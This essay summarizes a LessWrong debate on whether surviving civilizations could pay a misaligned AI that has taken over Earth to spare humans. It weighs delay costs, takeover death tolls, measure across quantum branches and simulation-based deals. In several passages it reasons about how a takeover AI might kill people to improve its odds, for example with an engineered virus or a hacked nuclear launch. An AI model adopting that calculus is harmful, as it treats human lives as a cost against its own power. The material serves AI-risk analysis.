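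Habryka first argued, in the comments on Matolcsi's post, that an AI that couldn't convert Earth into the ideal starting base would lose a "non-trivial fraction of the future". Matolcsi replied that he would be surprised if sparing people took more than a year. Habryka then granted that the loss might be fairly small for an AI whose victory was already guaranteed, though he still thought it too large to be worth accepting. He thought much of the loss comes before victory is certain, because someone could build another hostile AI or an asteroid could hit during each extra year.

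Ord's figures count against Habryka's first argument, since a delay would have to last millions of years before the AI lost a noticeable fraction of its universe. The second argument is much stronger, because the AI would lose everything if it were defeated. If leaving people alive adds a one-in-a-million chance of defeat, the AI loses a millionth of its universe on average, the same as from a 5,000-year delay. That would use up the whole payment in Greenblatt's example, where evolved life gives a millionth of its resources, even if the paying worlds and the lost worlds had equal measure.

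Nobody has estimated the size of this risk. The deal allows the AI to stop people from building dangerous technology, and an AI that already controls the planet could monitor them with a negligible share of its resources. People in shelters would presumably be easier to watch than people spread across the globe. The risk should also fall once the AI has spread to other stars, because a rival built on Earth couldn't easily catch up. But for an AI that has just taken power and whose hold on it is still weak, the risk could easily be the largest part of the cost.

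### Restraint during the takeover

The price rises even more steeply if the payers want the AI to limit the harm it does while taking over. Greenblatt's range covers only what the AI does once it has nearly complete control. In a later edit to the same comment, he wrote that changing the AI's takeover plans would cost much more than one ten-millionth.

Suppose the AI has two plans, and the one that kills more people is one percentage point more likely to succeed. Choosing the other plan means giving up, on average, 1% of its reachable universe, or about 200 million galaxies. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people it kills, so an AI that killed a tenth of humanity would lose one planet out of ten. He recognizes that this loss hardly matters to an AI trying to be the first to take over. The deal might discourage it from bombing Papua New Guinea for no reason,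 but not from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to power.

The table compares these costs for an AI with linear values that doesn't mind waiting.

| What the AI gives up | Fraction of its reachable universe |
|---|---:|
| The sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1 in 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Earth's matter | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| The whole Sun | At most 1 in 10²¹ |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion |
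| One year, with expanding aliens 100 million light years away | 1 to 3 in 100 million |
| Safety from an extra one-in-a-million risk of defeat | 1 in 1 million |
| One percentage point of its chance of taking over | 1 in 100 |

The figures down to the row with the aliens come from astronomy. The last two are examples of how much the AI would lose by taking a given risk, and the actual risks depend on how strong it is when it acts. A very powerful AI might be certain to win whether or not it spares humans, and would then lose almost nothing by sparing them, but a weaker one might need every advantage.

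The AI may also need time to bind itself, which Matolcsi admits may be hard to do reliably. If this took a century, the AI would lose only one part in 50 million at Ord's rate, but an AI with rivals close behind may not be able to wait that long.

### Deaths the payment may not prevent

So the deal could work exactly as intended and still leave a great many people dead. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt guesses that if a misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people then alive will die, and that there is a 25% chance of human extinction. He estimates the causes separately:

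- Industrial expansion kills about 30% of people on average and causes extinction in 15% of cases. This already allows for AIs that spare people out of kindness or because they expect payment.
- If expansion doesn't wipe everyone out, the takeover itself, along with earlier failed attempts, kills about 25% of people on average. It adds a 5% chance of extinction.
- There is an 8% chance that an AI kills many people because it specifically wants to, and a 4% chance that it kills everyone for that reason.

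Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His figures suggest that even if a payment prevented every death from industrial expansion, about a quarter of humanity would still die in the fighting. He later became a little more pessimistic about expansion, putting the chance that it kills more than half of all people at about 35%.

The commenters disagreed about how much killing people would help an AI. One thought that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that it could remove most of these dangers with an engineered virus once it had enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt answered that killing people early might provoke a stronger response, while an AI could gain power gradually without doing so. Sparing people might also help it keep human allies for a while.

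Greenblatt also pointed out that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. Other commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI may have no use for one. This weakens the comparison, and Greenblatt accepts that indiscriminate killing might help an AI in a way it doesn't help a human coup.

Another commenter worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by breaking into military systems or faking a launch order. Greenblatt thought that even a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would give an AI better odds than killing 30%. If the additional deaths would barely improve the AI's chances, even a modest reward from the payers could prevent them. Matolcsi made a similar point to Habryka, saying he didn't see why an AI would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina.

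### Living bodies and stored minds

The AI might use fewer resources if it scanned people's brains and let their bodies die. Habryka thought it might make quick scans and bring humanity back a few years later. This could reduce the delay, though it's unclear whether the aligned civilizations would accept it. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people only as uploads, meaning minds copied from brains and run on computers, would take about one trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping them physically alive would take more, and preserving Earth would take more still, though probably less than a billionth. At Ord's rate, the AI loses a trillionth in less than two days of delay.

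A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* was surprised that the gap between keeping people alive and storing scans of them was only about a thousandfold, because supporting people for generations seemed to take vastly more resources than storing data that nobody runs. Greenblatt replied that the long-term resource use is negligible in both cases. Even giving people a whole star after a few decades would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's resources. He said the delay at the start is what matters, when the AI has to gather people up and either house or scan them, and he thought the delay was comparable for both options. If it is, scanning saves the AI much less than his estimate of a trillionth suggests.

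Another commenter argued that keeping human bodies alive is wasteful. If each person is allotted 100 times their own weight in matter, or about eight tonnes, that matter could, at the physical limits of computing, do more in one second than all of today's computers could in about three billion years. This weakens the case for sparing humans less than it seems to, because any other eight tonnes of matter could do the same. At eight tonnes each, eight billion people would need about one part in 10³⁷ of the matter the AI could use.

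Running the stored minds would also take almost no resources. In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, Greenblatt estimated that it would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe and said that much of the burden comes from saving people in the first place. Even 10⁻²⁵ of the reachable starlight would give each of eight billion people about 500 billion watts, or about 4% of the 12 trillion watts that all of humanity now uses.

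An AI could also store the scans and never run them. Greenblatt agrees that this would amount to death, but he expects that any motive to run them would be enough, because doing so takes so few resources. Scanning can't save people who die before the AI has the machines to do it, and the most dangerous part of a takeover may come before then.

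## How much measure the paying civilizations have

If the aligned civilizations have as much measure as the lost worlds, giving up a millionth of their resources makes up for a year's delay 5,000 times over. With only a ten-thousandth as much measure, the same share makes up for about six months. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Habryka described such trades as a "potential multiplier on our success", so they would add little if few worlds went well. Greenblatt's first guess is that evolved life of all kinds controls about half of everything. Soares thinks that the survivors most like us may have less than one part in 10²² of the measure.

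### A 20% chance of success is not 20% of branches

Soares warns that giving humanity a 20% chance of building an aligned AI doesn't mean that 20% of the branches starting from today will succeed.

If a lottery pays out when the trillionth digit of π is 0 or 1, 20% is a sensible estimate of your chance of winning until you look up the digit. But the digit is the same in every branch, so you win in all of them or in none. If the lottery depended instead on a quantum event with a 20% chance, you would win in branches that together have 20% of the measure.

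Humanity's success may depend mostly on facts that resemble the digit. Soares's examples include how hard the technical problem is, how readily people respond to argument and how sensibly governments act when public opinion shifts. He guesses that such facts make the outcome "grossly overdetermined", and that people are uncertain only about which outcome it will be. He compares this to the speed of light. We might think there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can travel faster than light, but we don't expect one photon in every billion to do it.

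Suppose there is a 20% chance that the alignment problem is easy enough for almost every branch to succeed, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that almost none does. The overall chance of success is about 20%, but the share of branches that succeed is either close to 100% or close to 0%. An AI that has taken over has evidence that the problem is hard, because hardly any AI would be in its position if the problem were easy.

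Matolcsi accepts the distinction between the two kinds of probability but disputes that the share of successful branches could be as small as Soares suggests.

### The price of one star

To show how fast measure can run out, Soares supposed that humanity is "75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory". Each coincidence halves the survivors' share of the measure, so ten leave them with about a thousandth, thirty with about a billionth, and 75 with 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. The lost worlds have nearly all the measure, so m is practically the same number. Even if the survivors give away everything they own, the AI in each lost world receives only about 3 × 10⁻²³ of a universe.

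Soares wrote that the survivors would struggle to buy a single star with this, and astronomers' counts support him. Ord puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at 10²¹ to 10²³, which makes the payment worth between 0.03 and 3 stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ as the number of stars that our radio signals will ever pass, which makes the payment worth a twentieth of a star. Its count for the whole observable universe, most of which we can never reach, is about 6 × 10²², which makes the payment worth about one and a half stars. Depending on the count, the point at which the survivors can no longer buy a whole star falls somewhere between the 70th toss and the 77th.

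Soares meant the figure of 75 as a threshold, not as an estimate of humanity's position. Matolcsi first answered as if it were an estimate, writing that he didn't believe humanity's chance of success was 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares later explained that 75 marks the point at which survivors can no longer buy a star, and that he wanted to ask which groups of survivors fall on which side of it.

But a star is a poor measure of how much the AI must be paid. After 75 tosses, survivors who gave all their resources could pay for more than 2,000 planets the size of Earth, but for only four millionths of a second of delay. They could pay for a full year only if success had depended on 32 tosses or fewer. If they gave a millionth of their resources, the limit would be 12 tosses. So the trade could fail even if the survivors could pay for far more than a star.

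The calculation also assumes that there is only one way to succeed. If any one of a million separate sets of 75 events would be enough, the survivors have about a million times as much measure, as if success had depended on 55 coin tosses instead of 75.

### Late and early splits

The number of tosses depends on when the survivors' branch separated from ours, and Soares sees a problem with both late and early separation. Survivors whose branch split off shortly before the takeover are almost the same people as those who died, and would presumably care about them most. But by then almost no chance event can stop the AI, so these survivors have hardly any measure. Branches that split off generations ago had far more time to turn out differently, and more of them survive. Their people, however, have an enormous number of other lost populations to pay for and no special attachment to ours.

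Soares and Matolcsi took some time to agree on what counted as a late split. Soares had written of the "last minute", which Matolcsi took to mean sixty seconds, but Soares had meant whatever date best suited Matolcsi's case. Greenblatt suggested using a person's own lifetime. People who care about their genetic copies could include any branch that split off after their birth, and people who care about shared life experiences could include any that split off after their 16th birthday. For most people, both dates are more than a decade ago.

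Soares thinks people are much stricter than this about who counts as themselves. He once watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat and lose. The friend was sad that a different person would get to eat it, although the winner in the other branch had been the same person until the coin landed.

Matolcsi answered the other half of the dilemma by arguing, correctly, that only the ratio of surviving to lost populations matters, because an early split produces many of both. Suppose a civilization splits into 1,000 histories of equal measure, of which ten succeed. Each successful history has to pay for 99 lost ones, so m is 1/99. If every history then splits into a billion, there are 990 billion lost populations and ten billion surviving ones, so m is still 1/99.

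He would therefore start much further back than today. He sees no reason to ask how often humanity succeeds from its present position rather than from its position 200 years ago. The successful civilizations only have to be similar enough to ours that his proposal is evidence that they would make it too. He thinks it would be enough if some of their people had once been unsure whether their AI would turn out well.

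An early split may still weaken the payers' motive. Greenblatt expects people in branches that separated 35 years ago to pay for us, since anyone over 50 exists in both branches and may care about the other versions of themselves and their children. He guesses that they would care at least a tenth as much as if the branches had not diverged. If the branches had split 200 years ago, nobody alive today would exist in the other branch, and the payers would be helping distant relatives. But even a hundredfold drop in their generosity would be equivalent to fewer than seven coin tosses.

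Soares imagined an opponent making a similar case with dath ilan, a fictional world whose people are far more competent than ours. Suppose one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan and survives, while nearly all the others fail. If the survivors spend a millionth of their resources on the lost worlds, each lost world receives on average a quadrillionth of a universe. Soares put the amount even lower and had his opponent call it "enough to keep the lights running". He objected that the survivors would have trouble telling which worlds had really been lost. The payment is also too small, because a quadrillionth of a universe makes up for less than three minutes of delay.

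The date of the split also affects whether promising payment today does any good. Matolcsi thinks our deciding to pay is evidence that luckier people decide the same, so our decision helps save us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter pull a woman from a burning building and says he would do it too if he were big and strong, but who deserves hardly any credit for the rescue. Matolcsi accepted the comparison if the payers are as remote as dath ilan, but not if they are genetic copies of people now alive. He asked whether he should plead only with people over 40 to make the promise if humanity's chance was one in a million 40 years ago and has since dropped to 2⁻⁷⁵.

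### Chance events and the value of safety work

Matolcsi found it hard to believe that 75 coincidences separate us from success, even over a period of five years, because the world seemed more chaotic to him than that. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip development while the president of El Salvador is persuaded to legalize designer baby experiments that turn out to work. Such events have little to do with the facts of computer science, but they could affect whether anyone solves the alignment problem. For survival to be as rare as 2⁻⁷⁵, practically every such route would have to fail.

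Soares replied that a ratio of this size wouldn't shock him and would mean only that humanity was not "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm away from the other outcome".

Matolcsi then asked why Soares worked on AI safety. Tiny physical disturbances decide which sperm reaches an egg, so quantum chance produced Soares rather than a less gifted sibling. If all the quantum events of the past 50 years could change humanity's chance of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then Soares's whole life could not change it by more. In that case, he could do more good by buying bed nets against malaria, whose benefit in years of healthy life is fairly easy to calculate.

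Soares questioned the relevance of determinism. If you lived in a fully deterministic universe and didn't know whether it would survive, he argued, you wouldn't give up merely because the answer was fixed. Another commenter compared safety work to voting, which can be worthwhile even if one person's vote changes nothing. Both replies explain why someone might act when the outcome is fixed, but neither addresses Matolcsi's point about how much the work matters. Who does the work depends on chance, so if the work matters much, chance must matter too.

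Soares partly agreed on that point. He said that his pessimism about 75 events applied much more to years than to decades, because over 50 years quantum chance can change who is born. Matolcsi doubted that shortening the period would help Soares. In any year, an important researcher has perhaps a 0.1% chance of dying, falling seriously ill or losing a career to scandal, and many others lose weeks to minor illnesses. Matolcsi estimated that a branch luckier than 90% of the others would contain about a hundredth of a year more work like Soares's than a typical branch. If that made almost no difference to the chance of success, a full year of the work could reduce the risk by at most about 2⁻⁶², or one in 5 × 10¹⁸. Matolcsi granted that the stakes might justify the work even then, but he thought Soares should switch to working on malaria if the figure were 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻⁷⁵.

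Greenblatt put numbers on the same argument. He guessed that Soares was 35 and assumed that takeover would be at least one in 10 billion more likely if Soares had never existed. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have determined whether someone like him existed. One event can therefore change the risk by about one in 10 billion, trillions of times more than 2⁻⁷⁵. For a split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined about ten quantum events that spare Soares an illness and give him one more week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so the change in risk is about one in 10 trillion. He expected that lucky events in better places could change the risk much more.

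Greenblatt called the argument messy and pointed out a gap in it himself. His figure for the value of Soares's work is an average over everything that might be true about our situation, but the trade depends on how many branches survive in our actual situation. Suppose there is a 99% chance that humanity is doomed in all but 2⁻⁷⁵ of its branches, and a 1% chance that the outcome is close enough for Soares's work to change the risk by one in 100 million. On average his work changes the risk by one in 10 billion, as Greenblatt assumed, but in the 99% case the survivors still can't buy a star.

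Soares took roughly this position, agreeing that in some plausible worlds fewer than 75 events would save us from here, and that these are the worlds that make his choices meaningful. If Earth is doomed, his best guess was that saving it now would take more than 75, though he hadn't thought about it in detail and expected that a good argument could change his mind. He thought 75 would very likely have been enough starting 50 years ago, but very likely not for people who can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories approaching. As a rough rule, he suggested that the number of events needed is about the number of yes-or-no choices it would take to specify an aligned AI, given what people already know, since luck has to settle whatever they haven't worked out.

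So the replies by Matolcsi and Greenblatt refute only the view that every plausible version of our situation has a chance of success as low as 2⁻⁷⁵. Someone can value safety work and still believe that if we fail, we were probably never close to succeeding. Soares still held this view in his summary of the discussion. He expected failure to "correlate across branches" and doubted that surviving humans would have much to pay with.

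Even if Greenblatt's lower figures are correct, the trade still doesn't work. Survivors who gave away everything could make up for about half a year of delay if they had one ten-billionth of the measure, and for less than five hours if they had one ten-trillionth. Greenblatt admitted that one branch in 10 billion would be "rough from a trade perspective". Matolcsi likewise told Soares that he could consistently put the chance at one in a billion, and that it would then be hard to make up for a year's delay. They still disagree about how many branches starting from recent years succeed. Greenblatt said he was "super unconfident" about how much a single quantum event changes, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

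### Which number belongs in m

If luck decides the outcome, m should be the actual ratio of the paying worlds' measure to the lost worlds' measure. If facts like a digit of π decide it, m could instead be how probable success seemed before anyone knew those facts, which can differ vastly from the actual ratio.

In the earlier example, there is one chance in five that the problem is easy and four in five that it is hard. An AI that has taken over in the hard case and counts only branches that exist finds almost nobody to pay it. But before anyone knew the difficulty, the payers had a weight of 0.2 and the lost worlds a weight of 0.8, so m is 1/4. If the payers give a millionth of their resources, the payment is then 1,250 times what the AI loses from a year's delay.

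To use the larger number, the AI has to do something stranger than trade with another branch. In the hard case there are practically no payers anywhere, so sparing people means fewer paperclips across all of reality. The AI would spare them only because the same policy would have produced more paperclips if the problem had been easy. The payers in the easy case have to be just as unusual, since they give up planets for people who, as it turned out, hardly exist in any branch.

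Decision theorists study this problem with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. In one version, a reliable predictor looks up a digit of π. If the digit is even, he gives you $10,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid him $100 if it had been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, and he asks for $100. Nobody receives the $10,000 in any branch, because the digit is the same in all of them. An agent that is updateless about the digit pays anyway, because paying looked like the better policy before anyone checked the digit.

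Greenblatt had this sort of agent in mind when he argued that the other worlds need not exist. James Faville defended the larger number at more length in the same discussion. He thinks trading partners should take into account the physical facts about a civilization up to roughly the present, but ignore the logical facts they would need to work out whether it succeeds. He, too, compares this to ignoring a digit of π. For the sake of argument, he assumes humanity has a 15% chance of an aligned AI ending up with all of the measure, and he expects partners to discount humanity's offers by roughly that factor instead of by 2⁻⁷⁵.

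Faville sees an advantage in dealing with partners who may not exist, because an agent has more offers to choose from. But the agent will often give up resources for nothing, so the offers have to be good enough to make up for this. He thinks agents who mainly want insurance may insist on partners who exist, since they care more about avoiding a terrible outcome than about doing well on average.

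Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter on Matolcsi's post, would not take part in such a deal. He cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist. Dai found this position puzzling because someone who holds it will sometimes want to bind their later self, as the hitchhiker does in the desert, even though the later self knows more about which world is real. DiGiovanni answered that the later self has different incentives, since once he is at the cash machine he is better off keeping his money. An AI that reasoned as he does would use the physical measure at most, and if it cared only about its own branch, it would ignore the payers.

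Which number an updateless AI would use depends on how much of its knowledge it sets aside. If it sets aside only which branch it is in, it uses the physical measure. If it also sets aside how hard the alignment problem is, it uses the earlier probability. The hitchhiker was in the desert before he reached town, so he can ask what looked best then. An AI trained on human writing may never have had a time when it could reason about such trades but knew nothing about human competence. It would then have to choose an imaginary starting point, and nobody has shown which one it would choose.

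The offer might work better if the AI has to decide early, while it is still unsure whether humans would have succeeded. One commenter argued that an AI would need evidence, such as how intelligent humans are, before it could become almost certain that they would never have succeeded. Matolcsi's terms require it to commit early, perhaps before it has looked for that evidence. Habryka replied that acausal trade normally takes place between superintelligences, which can spend as long as they like working things out. Bushnaq also pointed out that the AI would be much smarter than we are and might be very confident about humanity's chances even if we are not.

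Matolcsi suggests several ways to keep the AI from becoming too confident. The simulators could include civilizations even less coordinated than ours, so that an AI in a badly run world suspects that more competent humans are simulating it. They could simulate worlds with a much smaller reachable universe, so that the AI suspects its simulators are far richer than anyone it can see. Or they could tamper with a simulated AI's thinking so that it underestimates humanity's chances. A real AI that estimated those chances as low would then have reason to distrust its estimate. Matolcsi has moral doubts about the tampering.

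Greenblatt thought simulating less competent worlds would sway only AIs that follow causal decision theory or reason badly about such matters. He agreed that competent civilizations might have reason to help less competent ones if they had settled on this policy before knowing which kind they were. But he didn't think the smaller universes would work the same way, since payers would still have to give more to influence places with more measure. His objection applies to any AI that compares total payments. If the AI uses the physical measure, the simulators can't change how much they are able to pay by changing what it believes about its surroundings.

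The physical measure is therefore the safer number for a civilization deciding what to offer. The trade works with the larger number only if the AI and the payers both disregard what they know about how hard the problem is. They don't need to disregard it if the physical measure is large enough.

### What the payers can afford

The table shows what happens at four values of m if the payers give a millionth of their resources, the share that Greenblatt assumed. The cost c is one part in 5 billion for a year's delay at Ord's rate. The last column instead sets c to one part in a million, the average loss from a one-in-a-million risk of defeat.

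| Measure ratio (m) | Payment (m × s) if s is 1 in 1 million | Payment divided by c for a year's delay | Share needed to cover the delay | Share needed to cover the risk of defeat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | 500 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1/200,000 | 1 in 5 | More than everything |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | About 10⁻¹⁹ | More than everything | More than everything |

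The top row is close to the view of a commenter who put the chance of an aligned AI at 10%, give or take a factor of ten. The second matches a pessimistic figure that Greenblatt considered for the share of resources controlled by evolved life. Under Matolcsi's equal division of the universe among eight billion people, 16 people could pay for the delay at the top row's value, and 1,600 could at the second's.

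In the third row, 1.6 billion people would have to give up everything they own. A civilization might do that to save itself, but it is hard to imagine one doing it for strangers in another branch. But if keeping people only as stored minds takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, as Redwood Research estimated, a thousandth of the payers' resources would cover it.

Bushnaq likewise expects people to get less when their chance of winning was small. He compares humanity and the AI to Bob and Alice, who could fight over a chocolate pie but settle instead. If Bob would probably have lost the fight, he gets only a sliver. Bushnaq doesn't know whether such a small share would keep humanity alive for a billion years, a year or an hour.

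## Whether payers can identify the right AI and the right people

The condition m × s > c assumes that the payers spend their resources on something the AI wants. But misaligned AIs could want very different things, and the payers never meet the ones they want to influence. Soares raised this problem in the comments on his 2022 essay. He expected something more like 1% of humanity's branches surviving, 1% making paperclips, 1% making giant gold obelisks, and so on, rather than 1% surviving and the other 99% making paperclips. The survivors would struggle to work out what had killed the people in the other branches. If they guessed paperclips, an AI that wanted obelisks would gain nothing and have no reason to spare anyone.

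Matolcsi answered in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the objection makes no sense for his simulations, because the AI receives the planets and can build what it likes. The objection does apply to the version without simulations, where the payers have to decide what to build.

### One draw in each branch

In a comment on Matolcsi's post, quetzal_rainbow argued that there are too many possible AIs to pay. If it takes 100 yes-or-no answers to specify which misaligned AI humanity has built, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. (The commenter's figure was higher because of an arithmetic error, but the conclusion is the same.) A civilization that offered each AI ten planets would need 1.3 × 10³¹ planets. By Ord's figures, the reachable universe contains enough usable matter for only about 10²⁶ Earths, so the civilization could pay only one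 AI in 130,000. If it divided everything equally instead, each AI would receive less than a ten-thousandth of a planet in return for giving up a whole one.

Matolcsi replied that no single civilization has to pay every possible AI. In each branch where humans succeed, they can "spin a big quantum wheel" and pay only the AI that comes up. The wheel splits the branch, so every possible AI comes up somewhere. An AI with a measure of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ among the lost worlds receives payment in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the paying branches. What it gives up and what it gets shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

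Suppose, for example, that aligned civilizations have a measure of 0.2 and the lost worlds have 0.8, so m is 1/4, and that only four kinds of AI take over. Each paying civilization picks one kind at random, with the same probabilities as among the lost worlds, and spends ten planets on that AI's goal. The table weights all planets by measure.

| What the AI wants | Measure of the worlds it takes over | Measure of the branches that pick it | Planets it gives up | Planets it receives |
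|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paperclips | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Gold obelisks | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Corkscrews | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Staples | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Every AI receives two and a half planets for each one it gives up, the same as it would if paperclips were the only goal an AI could have.

The payers could also divide their ten planets among the four goals in every branch, and an AI with linear values wouldn't mind. But with 2¹⁰⁰ goals, each would get about a twentieth of a gram of matter per branch, which isn't enough for a paperclip. Picking one goal at random avoids this problem.

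The payers don't have to get the odds exactly right. In the example, they should pick paperclips half the time. If they picked them only a quarter of the time, the paperclip maximizer would still receive 1.25 planets for each one it gave up. Refusing would be better for it only if they picked paperclips less than a fifth of the time. So the more generous the offer, the more the payers can misjudge the odds. Matolcsi thinks they could estimate the odds well by simulating how such AIs come about, although he was "a little worried" that he had the argument wrong.

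Greenblatt's point that the other branches need not exist applies here too. An updateless AI compares the chance it had of taking over with the chance humans had of succeeding and picking its goal, so it doesn't matter how small both chances are.

Another commenter applied the same reasoning to people. Suppose you try to bring back a dead friend by filling a computer file with random quantum bits. You will almost certainly get someone else. But if people in enormous numbers of branches do the same, someone in another branch will get your friend, and you will get someone else's. Similarly, a payer who models the wrong AI has modelled the right one for some other branch. The commenter concluded that we can ignore these errors and ask only how likely humanity is to build an aligned AI.

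The errors cancel out only if every wrong guess in one branch matches someone who lived in another. If most random files describe people who never lived in any branch, most attempts won't bring back anyone's friend.

### Goals the payers won't serve

The payers may also pick an AI whose goal they are unwilling to advance. Matolcsi would accept some strange goals, such as filling space with rats on heroin. But AIs trained on human data may have strong preferences about what happens to people or other sentient beings, and giving such an AI ten planets could be an atrocity. He thinks this is one of the likelier ways his plan could fail.

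In such cases he would look for a compromise. An AI that loves hunting foxes might agree to hunt only robot foxes that feel nothing, in return for thirty planets instead of ten. If no compromise is possible, the AI can predict that nobody will pay it, so the people in its world have no protection. The payers can still make deals with all the other AIs.

Matolcsi also imagines an AI that suffers constantly because so little of the universe is paperclips, but doesn't want to die before it has made more of them. The simulators couldn't create such an AI under his rule that every being they create should end up glad to exist. If one arose in reality, it could infer from its misery that it wasn't in one of their simulations, and might then kill everyone. He considers this unlikely and wouldn't break the rule to prevent it.

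### Plausible worlds and real ones

Soares raised a stronger objection, that the payers "have trouble distinguishing populations that never were, from populations that were and then weren't." Even if they pick at random, they have to pick from the AIs and civilizations that seem plausible to them, and most of those may not exist in any branch with noticeable measure.

In Soares's dath ilan example, the survivors could toss thirty quantum coins to choose one of the billion lost civilizations, but only if they had a list. He compared the real histories to thin, wiggly curves etched all over a disk. Choosing only points that are on the real curves is much harder than choosing a random point and drawing a curve that could have passed through it.

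His other comparison was with gas in a box. Suppose someone releases a mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, from one corner of the box and lets it bounce around for 13 billion years. You then measure its pressure and temperature and try to work out where the molecules are. You can easily write down an arrangement that fits your measurements. But if you ran the laws of physics backward from the real arrangement, every molecule would return to the corner, and practically none of the arrangements you could write down would do that.

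Physicists measure this kind of uncertainty as entropy. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty that a single yes-or-no answer removes, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. If the corner takes up an eighth of the box, knowing that a molecule started there answers three such questions: left or right, front or back, and top or bottom. Someone who knows only the pressure and temperature is therefore missing about three bits per molecule, or 2 × 10²⁴ bits in all. To get that information by calculating forward, you would have to start from when the gas was in the corner. Guessing its arrangement ten minutes ago doesn't help, because it had already spread out by then.

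Soares thought the payers would be in the same position with lost civilizations. They can invent a convincing one, but to know whether it really existed, they might have to calculate much of the history of the universe from the big bang onward. If their picture of what AIs want has N more bits of entropy than reality does, only about one offer in 2ᴺ goes to an AI that exists. The condition for the trade becomes

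m × s × 2⁻ᴺ > c

Suppose the payers in the earlier example can't rule out twelve further goals that no AI ever has, and three quarters of the payers pick one of those goals. This two-bit error means each real AI receives a quarter as much, or 0.625 planets for each one it gives up, so it will refuse. For it to accept, the payers would have to offer more than sixteen planets instead of ten.

Each bit by which humanity falls short halves its chance of success. Soares guessed that the payers would be at least 50 bits short even if they spent whole stars on the problem. With that shortfall, payers who gave away everything could make up for less than two and a half minutes of delay, even if the paying and lost worlds have equal measure. Soares also concluded that if only one in a billion of humanity's distant branches survives, the survivors couldn't buy a star, "unless I flubbed my math". His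 conclusion holds with Ord's figures, which imply that the survivors could pay for at most a tenth of a star, or for about a ten-millionth of a second of delay.

He thought the gap could easily be 1,000 bits, which would make any payment worthless. The AI would see the survivors frantically offering all sorts of junk, almost none of which it wanted.

### What the AI can tell from inside

Matolcsi didn't see how the objection could apply to simulations. If the AI knew better than the payers which worlds really occur, it could notice that they had invented its world. But he saw no reason why a young AI would know more about this than the superintelligent advisers of a civilization that owns many galaxies.

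Matolcsi asked Soares to imagine that only two AIs exist, a paperclip maximizer and a corkscrew maximizer. One is real, and the other is in a simulation that aliens run in another galaxy. The two worlds look very different, but neither AI can tell whether its own is real. God tells them all this and adds that if they each give up a planet, the simulated AI will get ten real planets in return and the real AI will get nothing. Matolcsi expects both to give up the planet, because with even odds of being the simulated one, each gains four and a half real planets on average. So the aliens have influenced the real AI without simulating it or knowing what it wants.

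Soares replied that God's announcement is a "sleight of hand", because nobody tells a real AI that there are only two candidates. Let p be the probability that the AI is in an ordinary branch that goes back to the big bang. The simulators could have chosen any of about 2ᴺ worlds, so the probability that it is in a simulation of this particular world is about p × 2⁻ᴺ. Unless they run an exponentially large number of simulations, the AI can be almost certain that it is real. The payers couldn't give ten planets to each of so many AIs.

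Habryka similarly answered that an AI with good starting assumptions should be able to tell whether it is the kind of AI that exists only in simulations. Soares thought this was partly wrong, because the payers would discard any AI that could tell.

Matolcsi answered that the factor of 2⁻ᴺ applies to both possibilities. Suppose four histories look equally plausible to anyone who can't calculate the universe from the beginning, but only the first really happens. An AI sees the first history. If it is real, it had one chance in four of seeing this history, as far as it could have known. The chance is the same if it is in a simulation, so seeing this history doesn't help it work out whether it is real.

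He gave an example in which evolved life succeeds in half of all branches and runs two simulations each time. There are two simulated AIs for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, that the local species has two eyes, and the name of the person who built it. Some of these facts may be very unlikely in reality, but the AI doesn't know which, so it should keep its estimate at two thirds.

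Another LessWrong user, dxu, defended Soares by appealing to description length. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced what an observer sees. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. One program might compute the quantum multiverse and then pick out the AI's branch. Another might compute the same multiverse, pick out a branch containing an advanced civilization, and then find the right simulation within it. The second program is longer, so the AI should give it less weight.

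Many different programs could describe the AI as simulated, but dxu thought that even together they wouldn't make up for this. Simulations happen much later than the events they imitate, when there are exponentially more branches to choose from. Few of those branches contain a spacefaring civilization, fewer contain one that simulates its past, and fewer still contain one that is simulating exactly what this AI sees.

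Matolcsi thought that describing the real Earth takes as many bits as describing a simulated one on a server, because each description has to specify a branch, a planet and a time. The simulators could even let life evolve on a real planet and watch it from space. Soares said this would be right if the simulators had only one possible simulation to run, but they have 2ᴺ to choose from, so it takes N more bits to specify which one they chose.

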